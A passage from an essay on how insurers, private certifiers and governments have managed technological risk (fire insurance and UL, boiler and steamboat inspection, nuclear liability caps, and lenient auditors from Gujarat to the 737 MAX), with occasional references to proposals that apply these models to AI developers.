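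The sociologist Marc Schneiberg told Rhodes that many insurance executives saw no benefit in prevention. They could tolerate high average losses as long as they could raise premiums to match. The historian Baranoff notes that in the 1880s some local associations began to charge owners more for defects such as missing fire doors. But Schneiberg says that fire-resistant buildings still did not usually get lower rates in 1904.

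Insurers could not tolerate a fire that destroyed much of a city at once. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted 68 insurers, and policyholders there recovered only about 40% of what they were owed. By 1904, when fire destroyed the centre of Baltimore, insurers had formed local cartels that kept premiums high enough to build up reserves. They paid about 90% of the Baltimore claims, but the higher premiums had not made such fires less likely.

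One likely reason insurers still supported UL is that they could not yet price the risk of electric wiring. They knew roughly how often wooden warehouses burned and could price that risk, but they had no such experience with wiring, and testing was a way to learn about it.

The factory mutuals behaved differently because their customers owned them. When a mutual paid out less in claims, it could return more of the premium to its members. In its first two years Atkinson's company charged about 1% of the sum insured. He later found that fires had cost over 60% of the premiums in one class of property and only 10% in another. If better protection moved a mill from the worse class to the better one, it would save about 0.5% of the mill's insured value each year at the original premium. Atkinson put the cost of pumps, pipes, hydrants and automatic sprinklers at about 2.5% of the value of the property,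 so the equipment would pay for itself in about five years. A mutual's members would share the saving, whereas an ordinary insurer that charged every mill the same rate would keep it.

After 1878 Atkinson's company inspected its mills every quarter and dropped those it could not bring up to standard. He told his colleagues that sprinklers must become a condition of cover, whatever they cost, and members had finished installing them by about 1900. The mutuals also investigated minor causes of fire. They found no safe lantern in use in their mills and spent five years helping to develop one. When they threatened to publish a warning about lubricating oils that gave off flammable vapour, the makers threatened to sue. A year later Atkinson looked for some of the bad oil for an experiment and found none on the market.

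The mutuals' good record overstates what they achieved, because they chose their members. Atkinson mentions a mutual that dropped a large property with tall, badly designed buildings as soon as it could. The worst of the buildings burned down soon afterwards, so dropping the owner saved the mutual a claim but did not prevent the fire. Atkinson also admits that mutual insurance was unsafe in crowded city districts, where a careful owner had no control over a dangerous neighbour.

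Ordinary insurers did more about prevention after 1904, as customers and state governments resisted further increases in premiums. The National Board inspected 55 large cities and recommended better water supplies, fire departments and building codes. Crawford and Goh report that 43 of the cities spent a total of $5 million on improvements within 18 months. Rhodes says the cities did so partly to lower their insurance rates. This avoided Atkinson's problem, because the reward went to a whole city and everyone in it could benefit from the work.

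### Who was left unprotected?

A well-made switch, like a sound boiler, protected the neighbours as well as its buyer. Insurers' testing left gaps where the danger to people differed from the danger to insured property.

Fire insurers paid for burnt buildings and their contents, and a building could survive a fire that killed the people inside. A fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre killed 581 people in 1903. The theatre had fireproof floors, roofs and partitions, but it had no exit signs and its fire escapes were exposed to the flames. The iron and steel building that housed New York's Triangle Shirtwaist Company withstood its 1911 fire well, but some of its doors opened inwards and one may have been locked. McSwain (2000), reviewing Wermiel's book *The Fireproof Building*, recounts how these fires led to stricter building codes on exits. Wermiel also credits codes and government contracts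 with driving the development of fireproof construction. The factory mutuals did require stairways walled off from the factory floor, but that also stopped fire from spreading between storeys.

UL later turned to accidents as well as fires, and by 1923 it had a council for injuries. But its early focus on fire had encouraged the use of asbestos, which was dangerous in another way. UL's first report, in 1894, found that a type of asbestos paper was fireproof but no good as electrical insulation. UL's own history acknowledges that UL and other fire experts helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools. The dust later proved deadly to people who mined the material, manufactured it or removed it from buildings, many of whom had never bought the product or lived with it. The same history says that asbestos also saved many lives, but gives no estimate of the lives saved or lost.

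### Crash tests for cars already on the road

In 1959, three associations representing 80% of the American car insurance market founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Crawford and Goh say that it at first supported other organisations' road safety work. In 1968, under William Haddon, who had been the first federal highway safety chief, it became a scientific organisation that carried out its own research.

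Insurers had a reason to share the cost. If one company paid for research that made every car safer, competitors that had paid nothing would see their claims fall too. The National Board had dealt with the same problem when it supported UL. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites UL and the highway institute as models for AI, and proposes an industry research body similar to the institute.

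Insurers funded this kind of research partly to reduce claims, but Crawford and Goh note that it also helped them justify their premiums at times of public criticism. That may explain why they paid for prevention even though, like the fire insurers before them, they could have tried to pass higher losses on to customers.

Much of the institute's early influence came through the federal government, whose rules, unlike the institute's advice, were binding on car makers. The institute's bumper tests in 1969 led to the first federal bumper standards, and its crash tests in 1973 led to fuel-system rules meant to prevent leaks and fires after rear-end crashes. In 1976 a congressional committee watched film of the institute's tests showing how airbags worked in frontal crashes.

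The institute's crash ratings work more like UL's label. They let buyers compare models before they buy, so a poor result can reduce a manufacturer's sales. Unlike the label, which shows only that a product has passed, a rating shows degrees of safety. This gives makers of acceptable cars a reason to improve them further, though only in the kinds of crash the institute tests.

Crawford and Goh report that road deaths have fallen since 1979, despite more vehicles and more miles driven. They credit safer cars, safer driving and stricter standards, but do not estimate how much the institute contributed. They also describe a 1990 head-on collision between two cars with airbags that left both drivers with only minor injuries, but one crash is weak evidence about cars in general. A better test would compare death rates in cars with good and poor ratings, adjusting for differences in drivers and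 use. The institute clearly influenced car design through federal rules, and this probably saved lives, but these figures cannot show how many.

Americans had bought cars by the million for decades before 1959, while many thousands of people died on the roads, so the institute did not create the market for cars. Because insurers were already paying for the crashes, they stood to gain from safer cars even if the institute never persuaded anyone to buy a car.

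Many of those payments went to people their customers had injured, so car insurers had a more direct interest in protecting third parties than fire insurers did. Some of the institute's work reflects that interest. Crawford and Goh credit its research with changes to the timing of yellow traffic lights and with limits on right turns at red lights, both of which can protect people outside the car. The fuel-system rules could save people in a car hit by another driver. But airbags do not protect pedestrians, and car buyers comparing crash ratings are likely to care most about the people inside.

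## Which technologies needed the state as well?

A boiler insurer could drop a careless owner and UL could withhold its label, but neither could stop the owner from running the boiler or the manufacturer from selling the product. Governments added that power for steamboats, aircraft and medicines. Nuclear power needed it too, but its builders first wanted a legal limit on what an accident could cost them, which no insurer could provide.

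### Steamboats

Boilers were bursting on American steamboats decades before Hartford opened. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826, and several other states followed. These laws applied only to travel within each state, and Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls them virtually ineffective.

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The U.S. Congress responded with a law under which federal judges appointed boiler inspectors, who could not have a stake in making engines or boilers. But the inspector's only income was the $5 the boat's owner paid for each visit, and the law set no standard for the inspection. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the inspections as often perfunctory when not fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, which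 should have made it easier for victims to sue, but few did, partly because many owners lacked the assets to pay damages.

A second act, in 1852, put the inspectors on the government's payroll. They had to test each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure, and they licensed engineers and pilots. The act also required a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with. A passenger steamboat that did not comply could not get papers. Some owners wanted parts of this law. Owners on the western rivers preferred the government to pay for inspection, and licensing may have appealed to them because it stopped their rivals from hiring cheap, untrained engineers.

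The historian John Burke told this story in 1966 as one of an unregulated industry that failed until Congress stepped in. Langlois and colleagues tested that account by estimating how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers. Their yearly figures give these averages:

| Period | Explosions | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 63 | 21 | 246 |
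| 1839–52 | 151 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 2 | 28 |

Travel was already much safer by the 1840s than in the 1830s, which counts against Burke. Langlois and colleagues credit better equipment and more concentrated ownership, which gave owners more reason to supervise their crews. The separately driven pump was an important improvement because older pumps stopped feeding water to the boiler whenever the boat stopped, and most explosions happened at or near docks.

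But the improvement was less steady than they suggest. The explosion rate barely fell between the early 1840s and 1852, and the death rate rose. They find no effect from the 1838 law and a large one from the 1852 law in a regression that allows for the general trend, the age of the boats and crowding. Explosions averaged 13 a year in the eight years before the second law and 6 a year in the eight years after, although traffic had grown by more than two-thirds. If the earlier trends had continued, there would have been about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860 instead of 47. That projection is rough, and the new pumps were spreading at about the same time. Still, the 1852 law very probably prevented many explosions.

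The researchers think the pressure test had the most effect. British insurers had found that the same kind of test missed corrosion, but the average western steamboat was little more than three years old, so bad construction was probably a bigger problem on these boats than slow wear.

Passengers travelled 31 million miles on the western rivers in 1825 and 1.4 billion in 1852. Fear had not kept them away, so the law did more for safety than for adoption. Safer boilers also protected people on the docks, but boats that carried no passengers stayed under the old inspection system for many years, so their crews and anyone standing nearby had to wait for the same protection.

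Aldrich (2007) finds in *Running Out of Steam* that federal inspection sharply reduced locomotive defects through the 1920s, though at a high cost, and that progress stalled after 1932.

### Aircraft

Aircraft makers asked the government to regulate them. After the First World War, pilots bought cheap surplus planes and toured the United States selling rides, without licences and often without much maintenance. Their crashes frightened customers away from the rest of the industry. In the early 1920s UL certified planes and pilots for insurers, but a touring pilot who flew uninsured needed no certificate.

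Manufacturers and would-be airlines therefore lobbied for federal rules, which would ground their most dangerous competitors and might persuade insurers and investors to trust the rest. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, remarked that it was unusual for an industry to want federal regulation. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced federal licences for pilots, certificates of airworthiness for planes and rules for air traffic. Traffic rules protect people on the ground and in other planes, but they work only if everybody follows them, so a laboratory could not have provided them by certifying individual planes.

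American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 400,000 in 1930. Much of that growth had causes other than the Act, including government airmail contracts, larger planes and the excitement over Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic flight in 1927. The Act also did not make flying safe at once, and 1929 was one of the worst years for airline crashes. Deaths per passenger-mile fell several-fold during the 1930s, but planes, radio and instruments were improving along with the rules, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

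### Medicines

In 1905 the American Medical Association set up a private council to evaluate drugs, and its journal refused advertisements for products that the council had not accepted. Manufacturers could still sell drugs without the council's acceptance. In 1937 a Tennessee firm sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent that the firm had not tested. The product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Officials could seize it only because the firm had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. From 1938 manufacturers had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it, and from 1962 they also had to give evidence that it worked.

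The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote *Reputation and Power* (2010), argues that approval of this kind helps create the market it regulates. Patients often cannot judge a drug even after taking it, because many would have recovered anyway and some get worse despite good treatment. A useless drug can therefore sell for years before it gets a bad reputation. Doctors who know this have reason to distrust every new drug, including the good ones. If a regulator can keep drugs off the market, firms with poor products are less likely to apply, and doctors can prescribe an approved drug they have never used. On this view, the FDA solves a lemons problem that a voluntary seal could only reduce.

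Critics answer that requiring approval also keeps useful drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Regulators have a motive for delay, since the public blames them when an approved drug kills people but seldom notices deaths caused by a late approval. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain in those years, so the American law probably caused only part of the decline.

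Carpenter could be right about confidence even if Peltzman is right about delay. Confidence is harder to measure, because almost every rich country now requires approval, which leaves few comparisons. Approval protects patients much more than third parties. When regulators review an antibiotic, for example, they consider whether it helps the person who takes it, and much less whether heavy use will breed resistant bacteria that infect someone else.

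### Why nobody would build a reactor without a cap

In the 1950s, American power companies could buy at most $60 million of liability insurance for a reactor. An accident might cost far more, and insurers had no record of past accidents to base a price on. Utilities and reactor suppliers were unwilling to risk their whole business on one plant. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes limits on liability as crucial to the start of the industry, which still considers them necessary for building new reactors.

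The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to buy $60 million of private insurance, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and capped total liability at $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains how the industry then took over the government's share. A 1975 amendment required every owner of a large reactor to contribute after a serious accident at anyone's plant, initially up to $5 million per reactor. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in 1982, those contributions could total $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, that reached the $560 million limit without federal money.

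The amounts are now much larger:

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Assessments after the accident | Every owner of a large reactor, up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | $0.75 billion |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

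The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion. The amounts for each site and reactor were still in force in August 2026, according to *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations. Owners need not pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full assessments could take more than six years.

Under the Act, a reactor's owner must give up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Neighbours of a Victorian boiler had no such protection. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* records that insurers advanced living expenses to families who left, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs, and no American accident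 has exceeded the first layer. But residents have little choice about relying on the Act, because every property and liability policy in the United States excludes nuclear accidents.

Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the system of shared assessments. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, a plant with six 77-megawatt units would need at most $74 million of private cover, and the government would pay any further damages up to the old limit of $560 million.

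### Three kinds of inspector

A pool of insurance companies called American Nuclear Insurers sells the first layer. Its specialist engineers regularly inspect plants and share their recommendations with the owners, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which recommends a similar scheme for AI developers. Unlike boiler insurers, the pool has also varied its premiums with a plant's safety record and the number of people living nearby.

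These price differences are probably too small to matter much. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak 2012) uses electricity prices and running costs at which a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $840,000 a day after those costs. Raising the premium by 30% would cost the owner less than half a day's earnings.

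The owners' mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants themselves. The NRC began to require this cover after Three Mile Island, where the clean-up cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. Each site must now have at least $1.06 billion of cover, which only the mutual sells. Trout notes that the mutual's members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so an owner who refused INPO's inspections would have trouble getting the insurance that the licence requires.

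The industry founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the accident. Its teams check each plant's equipment, procedures, staff skills and management. By 2010 they had done more than 1,200 reviews, or about one every two years at each plant. After each review, INPO grades the plant from one to five. It then uses the grades for what one chief executive called "management by embarrassment". Once a year the chief executives of the nuclear companies meet in private, and INPO's president shows them everyone's grades, starting with the best.

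INPO originally sent its detailed reports to the whole industry. Executives worried about the consequences of frank criticism, and inspectors began to soften their wording. INPO now gives each report only to the plant's owner. INPO's head says this has made discussions more open, but it also means people living near a plant cannot find out if the plant got a four.

INPO cannot close a plant, but it can put pressure on the people who run it. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, its inspectors found that managers were not enforcing proper standards, and a year later they found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote to the chief executive of Philadelphia Electric, which owned the plant, and met him privately, with little result. A panel of industry figures then criticised the senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement. Taylor and Wolak treat the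 case as proof of INPO's power, but embarrassment alone would probably not have been enough. The NRC had already ordered the plant to shut down in 1987, after it found operators asleep on duty, and INPO passed its warnings to the NRC as well as to the board.

The owners had a strong reason to police each other. A utility executive said after Three Mile Island that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak argue that another accident could have led the public to demand the closure of every nuclear plant, and utilities had other ways to make electricity. This explanation is more convincing than that of the blogger Devanney, who points to Price-Anderson, which had made the owners each other's insurers. The timing fits, but in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million a reactor for a rival's accident.

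Plants did become more reliable. Taylor and Wolak cite research finding that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell faster after 1979, and fell most at the plants with the worst records. American reactors produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and 91% in 2010. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC tightened its oversight in the same period, and companies with many reactors replaced companies with one. Changes in electricity pricing also rewarded owners who kept their plants running.

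Higher rewards for running a plant could tempt an owner to put off repairs, and Taylor and Wolak worry about old reactors that sell power when prices are very high. The evidence so far is reassuring. About half of American reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared them with the rest and found that safety improved after the sales. A reactor that breaks down earns nothing, so the new owners' interest in output also gave them a reason to prevent many kinds of fault. The study is weaker evidence about the rarest accidents, which such data can hardly measure.

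### Is the cap a subsidy?

The cap is a subsidy in the sense that owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of damage to a reactor core at 5% over ten years, apparently for the whole American fleet of 94. That is about 1 in 19,000 a year for each reactor. If one in ten of these accidents did $100 billion of damage to the public, the cap would spare owners about $84 billion each time, or an average of roughly $450,000 a year for each reactor. The protection is worth more to owners than this, because private insurers would charge much more than the average loss to cover something so large and uncertain, if they would cover it at all.

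Damage on that scale is possible. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The accident involved three reactors, and the American limit for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion.

Free-market critics think that the subsidy also makes companies less careful. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, written when INPO was new, proposed abolishing both Price-Anderson and the NRC so that insurers with their own money at risk would enforce safety standards. The American Institute for Economic Research's *Nuclear Power* (2026) likewise calls for the market to determine insurance and safety. Trout replies that a company without a cap is still judgment-proof against damages beyond what it owns, so a cap set well above that amount, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, makes more money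 available to victims than unlimited liability would. Trout also doubts that owners would spend more on safety if the cap were even higher.

This arrangement compensates victims well but does less to encourage care. After an accident that used up all the cover, the owner of the failed reactor would pay about $166 million towards the victims' claims, the same as the owner of every other reactor and about 1% of the total. The owner would also lose the reactor, which is a much stronger reason to be careful, but that loss is the same whether the plant is in a desert or beside a city. Removing the cap would change little, since the owner could not pay for a disaster like Fukushima anyway. The pressure to take the extra care that neighbours need has to come mainly from the NRC, which can refuse or withdraw a licence, and from the industry's fear of losing public consent.

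Price-Anderson therefore passes the test of adoption more clearly than any of the private schemes for boilers or electrical goods, although it persuaded utilities to build by limiting their losses rather than by showing that reactors were safe. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) describes the arrangement as a partnership of government, insurers and power companies that made the industry possible. Inspection by INPO and the NRC has probably reduced harm. Third parties can expect quick and fairly certain compensation after a moderate accident, but after a very large one they would depend on Congress.

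### When insurers left

Terrorism insurance gives a more recent example of a market that stalled without cover. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging separately for it. The attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, began to exclude terrorism when their contracts came up for renewal, and most states let insurers exclude it too.

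Banks were reluctant to lend on large buildings without this cover. The Real Estate Roundtable, a lobby group for property owners, reported in 2002 that the lack of cover had stalled or stopped more than $15 billion of property deals. The group had reason to overstate the figure because it was asking for federal help, and a recession was also hurting construction.

In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. It required insurers to offer terrorism cover and promised that the government would pay most of their losses from a very large attack. Marsh, an insurance broker, found that 27% of its larger American clients bought the cover in 2003 and 58% in 2005. Congress meant the programme to last three years but has repeatedly extended it.

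The Act brought insurers back, but it gave them little new reason to prevent attacks. They could ask for better barriers or evacuation plans at a building, but they had almost no influence over whether terrorists would strike. The government charged insurers nothing in advance for its protection, so it could not offer a lower price for covering safer buildings.

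## Why do some certifiers become lenient?

Manufacturers' fees have funded UL for most of its history, but in its early years it rejected about half the products submitted to it. Other certifiers funded by fees from the firms they check have passed products they had barely examined.

A firm that both chooses and pays its certifier can respond to a bad report by hiring a different one next year. Suppose a certifier makes a profit of £4,000 a year from a factory and expects to keep it as a client for five years. If the factory's product fails this year's test and the certifier reports it, the factory will move to a more lenient competitor and the certifier will lose £20,000. If the certifier passes the product anyway, there is a 2% chance that someone will find the fault and trace it to the certificate, which would cost the certifier £500,000 in damages and lost clients. The expected cost of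 the false pass is 2% of £500,000, or £10,000, so the certifier is £10,000 better off on average by being lenient.

In general, a false pass is profitable when

*b* > *p* × *c*

where *b* is the business that an honest report would lose, *p* is the chance of exposure and *c* is what exposure would cost the certifier. In the example, honesty becomes the better choice if *p* rises above 4%, if *c* rises above £1 million, or if the factory has no way to switch. Harm to bystanders counts only if a court would make the certifier pay for it. A certifier with assets of £300,000 is judgment-proof beyond that sum.

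Some certifiers would not issue a false pass at any price. But the clients they fail can go to certifiers who would, so lenient certifiers can gain business even if no certifier lowers its standards.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on why certifiers become lenient comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A 1996 court order required highly polluting plants to send the state regulator an audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no audit firm could check the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile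 plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees for each audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

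Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of plants under that system exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings were false passes.

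The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors. Readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have, which means some false reporting continued.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity over 70% of the time,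 compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% above the limit. The size of the reduction is less certain than the effect on honesty, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. The parts may also have depended on each other. Without repeat checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and still invented the readings. Even with those checks, they would still have had a reason to seek a reputation for leniency if they hadn't been randomly assigned.

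Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also mention audits that a plant commissions itself, without explaining how random assignment would apply to them. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that about half the technical and other posts at state pollution boards are vacant. More honest reports may therefore do less good than they did in Gujarat, where the regulator often punished the worst violations.

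### A privacy seal for websites

Leniency also affects who applies for a certificate. From the late 1990s, the company TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a seal certifying their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared certified and uncertified sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a firm he advised. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a test computer to check for spyware.

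By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it, and in Edelman's data untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have it. Sites with the seal were still less likely to be trustworthy after Edelman controlled for their popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

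TRUSTe's certification suffered from adverse selection. Sites with something to hide gain most from a seal, and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. Edelman found that the share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members rose from none in 1998 to 3.4% in 2006, though this assumes that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. Well-known companies had given the seal a good reputation, and less scrupulous companies could then benefit from that reputation by buying certification.

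TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that all the others had to make changes before they got the seal. The study and TRUSTe were partly measuring different things, because TRUSTe's rules did not restrict how much email a site sent or what software it offered, so a site could follow them and still be a nuisance. But TRUSTe was less rigorous than it claimed. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised yearly rechecks between 2006 and 2013.

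BBBOnLine, a rival that demanded more of applicants and took longer to approve them, had only three untrustworthy sites among the 287 it certified. That is too few for a reliable comparison with uncertified sites, but its record was clearly better than TRUSTe's. It attracted fewer sites and eventually closed its privacy seal to new applicants.

### Bonds, breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that packaged home loans into bonds paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them, and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating. The agencies ran the banks' data through statistical models without checking whether borrowers had told the truth about their incomes, and the models made too little allowance for a nationwide fall in house prices. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's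 top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

Honest analysts could have made the same mistakes about house prices, but there is some evidence that the fees mattered too. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

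The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the implants after checking PIP's procedures and documents. It did not test the finished implants, and has maintained that European rules did not require it to. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), PIP systematically hid the evidence from the certifier's auditors. But DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that French appeal judges saw an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel that PIP bought and the number of implants it made. According to an answer to a question in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, the French medicines agency discovered the fraud by inspecting the factory after noticing that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually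 often.

In the third case, the manufacturer employed the checkers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. It left much of the 737 MAX's safety assessment to them, including the assessment of MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down. The original safety analysis covered a version that acted only in rare conditions. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful and allowed a single faulty sensor to trigger it, but FAA specialists did not fully understand the change. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

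Boeing could not have switched to an easier regulator, but the FAA relied on Boeing employees to do the checking, and Boeing controlled their careers. The FAA's formal authority over the company did not remove this conflict of interest. In a 2016 internal survey that a congressional committee later published, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure.

### What keeps certifiers honest?

Liability raises the cost of a false pass, but only if courts impose it reliably. A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland responsible in 2013. Two years later an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). France's highest court overturned that decision in 2018, according to a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In 2021 the Aix court ordered TÜV Rheinland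 to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, or about €40 million, but other courts ruled differently. In May 2023, 13 years after the fraud was discovered, the highest court quashed all or part of several of these judgments and sent the case to Lyon. At an interest rate of 5%, a penalty 13 years away costs a firm only about half as much as the same penalty today.

France's highest court, the Cour de cassation (2023), clarified that if there are signs that a device breaks the rules, the certifier must examine the devices, check the records of raw materials or visit without warning. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes later French rulings that a certifier could be liable for not making such visits. These rulings give certifiers a strong reason to act on warning signs, but less reason to look for them. The American ruling on the boiler Hartford had certified had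 a similar weakness, since it protected inspectors who followed normal practice.

Penalties can also be too small. TRUSTe settled the FTC's case for $200,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). That was less than $200 for each missed review, which may well have been less than the reviews would have cost.

An insurer that inspects the products it covers pays when one fails, whether or not a court finds the insurer negligent. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor, argues that this gives insurers a strong reason to judge risks accurately. Weil's example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund and whose ratings include how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

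But insurers need enough money at stake to stay strict. British boiler insurers could lose so little in an explosion that skipping an inspection might save them money. Weil accepts that a similar problem arises in extreme catastrophes, where the damage would far exceed what an insurer could pay and the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

Random assignment and repeat checks avoid this problem, since they work even if the checker has little money. But they need an authority that can make firms accept the auditor they are assigned. In every other audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited firm hired its own auditor. They also note that yearly reassignment would suit some kinds of work badly, such as financial auditing, where an auditor may need a long time to learn a client's books.

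Another option is for the people who rely on the certificate to pay for it. By the 1760s, marine insurers who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London were paying for a private register that graded ships. They would lose money if a bad ship got a good grade, so they had no reason to be lenient. They had less reason to worry about grading a good ship too low, because they could charge more to insure it. In the late 1790s they began to grade ships largely by age and place of construction, which favoured ships built on the Thames. Shipowners objected and started their own register in 1799.

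The rivalry nearly ruined both registers, and they merged in 1834 to form what is now Lloyd's Register. Its committee had equal numbers of merchants, shipowners and insurers. After the merger, shipowners paid for surveys, but they shared control of the standards with people who would lose money if the surveys were too lenient. It is hard to know which of the original registers was more accurate without loss rates for the ships in each. But the dispute shows that a checker paid by the users of its reports can also be biased, usually towards excessive caution.

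### Why has UL stayed strict?

Weil thinks UL's tests remain rigorous, although manufacturers pay for them, because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. They want safe goods, so manufacturers want a label that buyers can trust. The other cases show how far this explanation goes:

| Certificate | Who chose or employed the checker | Who was most at risk | Could they tell in time that a pass was false? |
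|---|---|---|---|
| UL label | The manufacturer | Buyers and their insurers | Insurers sometimes could, from their claims |
| Gujarat pollution audit | The plant | People living nearby | Rarely |
| TRUSTe seal | The website | The site's visitors | Rarely |
| Mortgage bond rating | The bank selling the bond | Investors | A few did |
| Approval of PIP implants | The manufacturer | Patients | Often not for years |
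| Approval of the 737 MAX | The manufacturer | Passengers and crew | No |

Gujarat fits Weil's account well. People buying cloth have little reason to care what the mill discharged into a river, so an honest audit was worth almost nothing to them. But in the other four failures, most of the people at risk were customers or users of the product, and their interest in safety did not make the certifiers strict.

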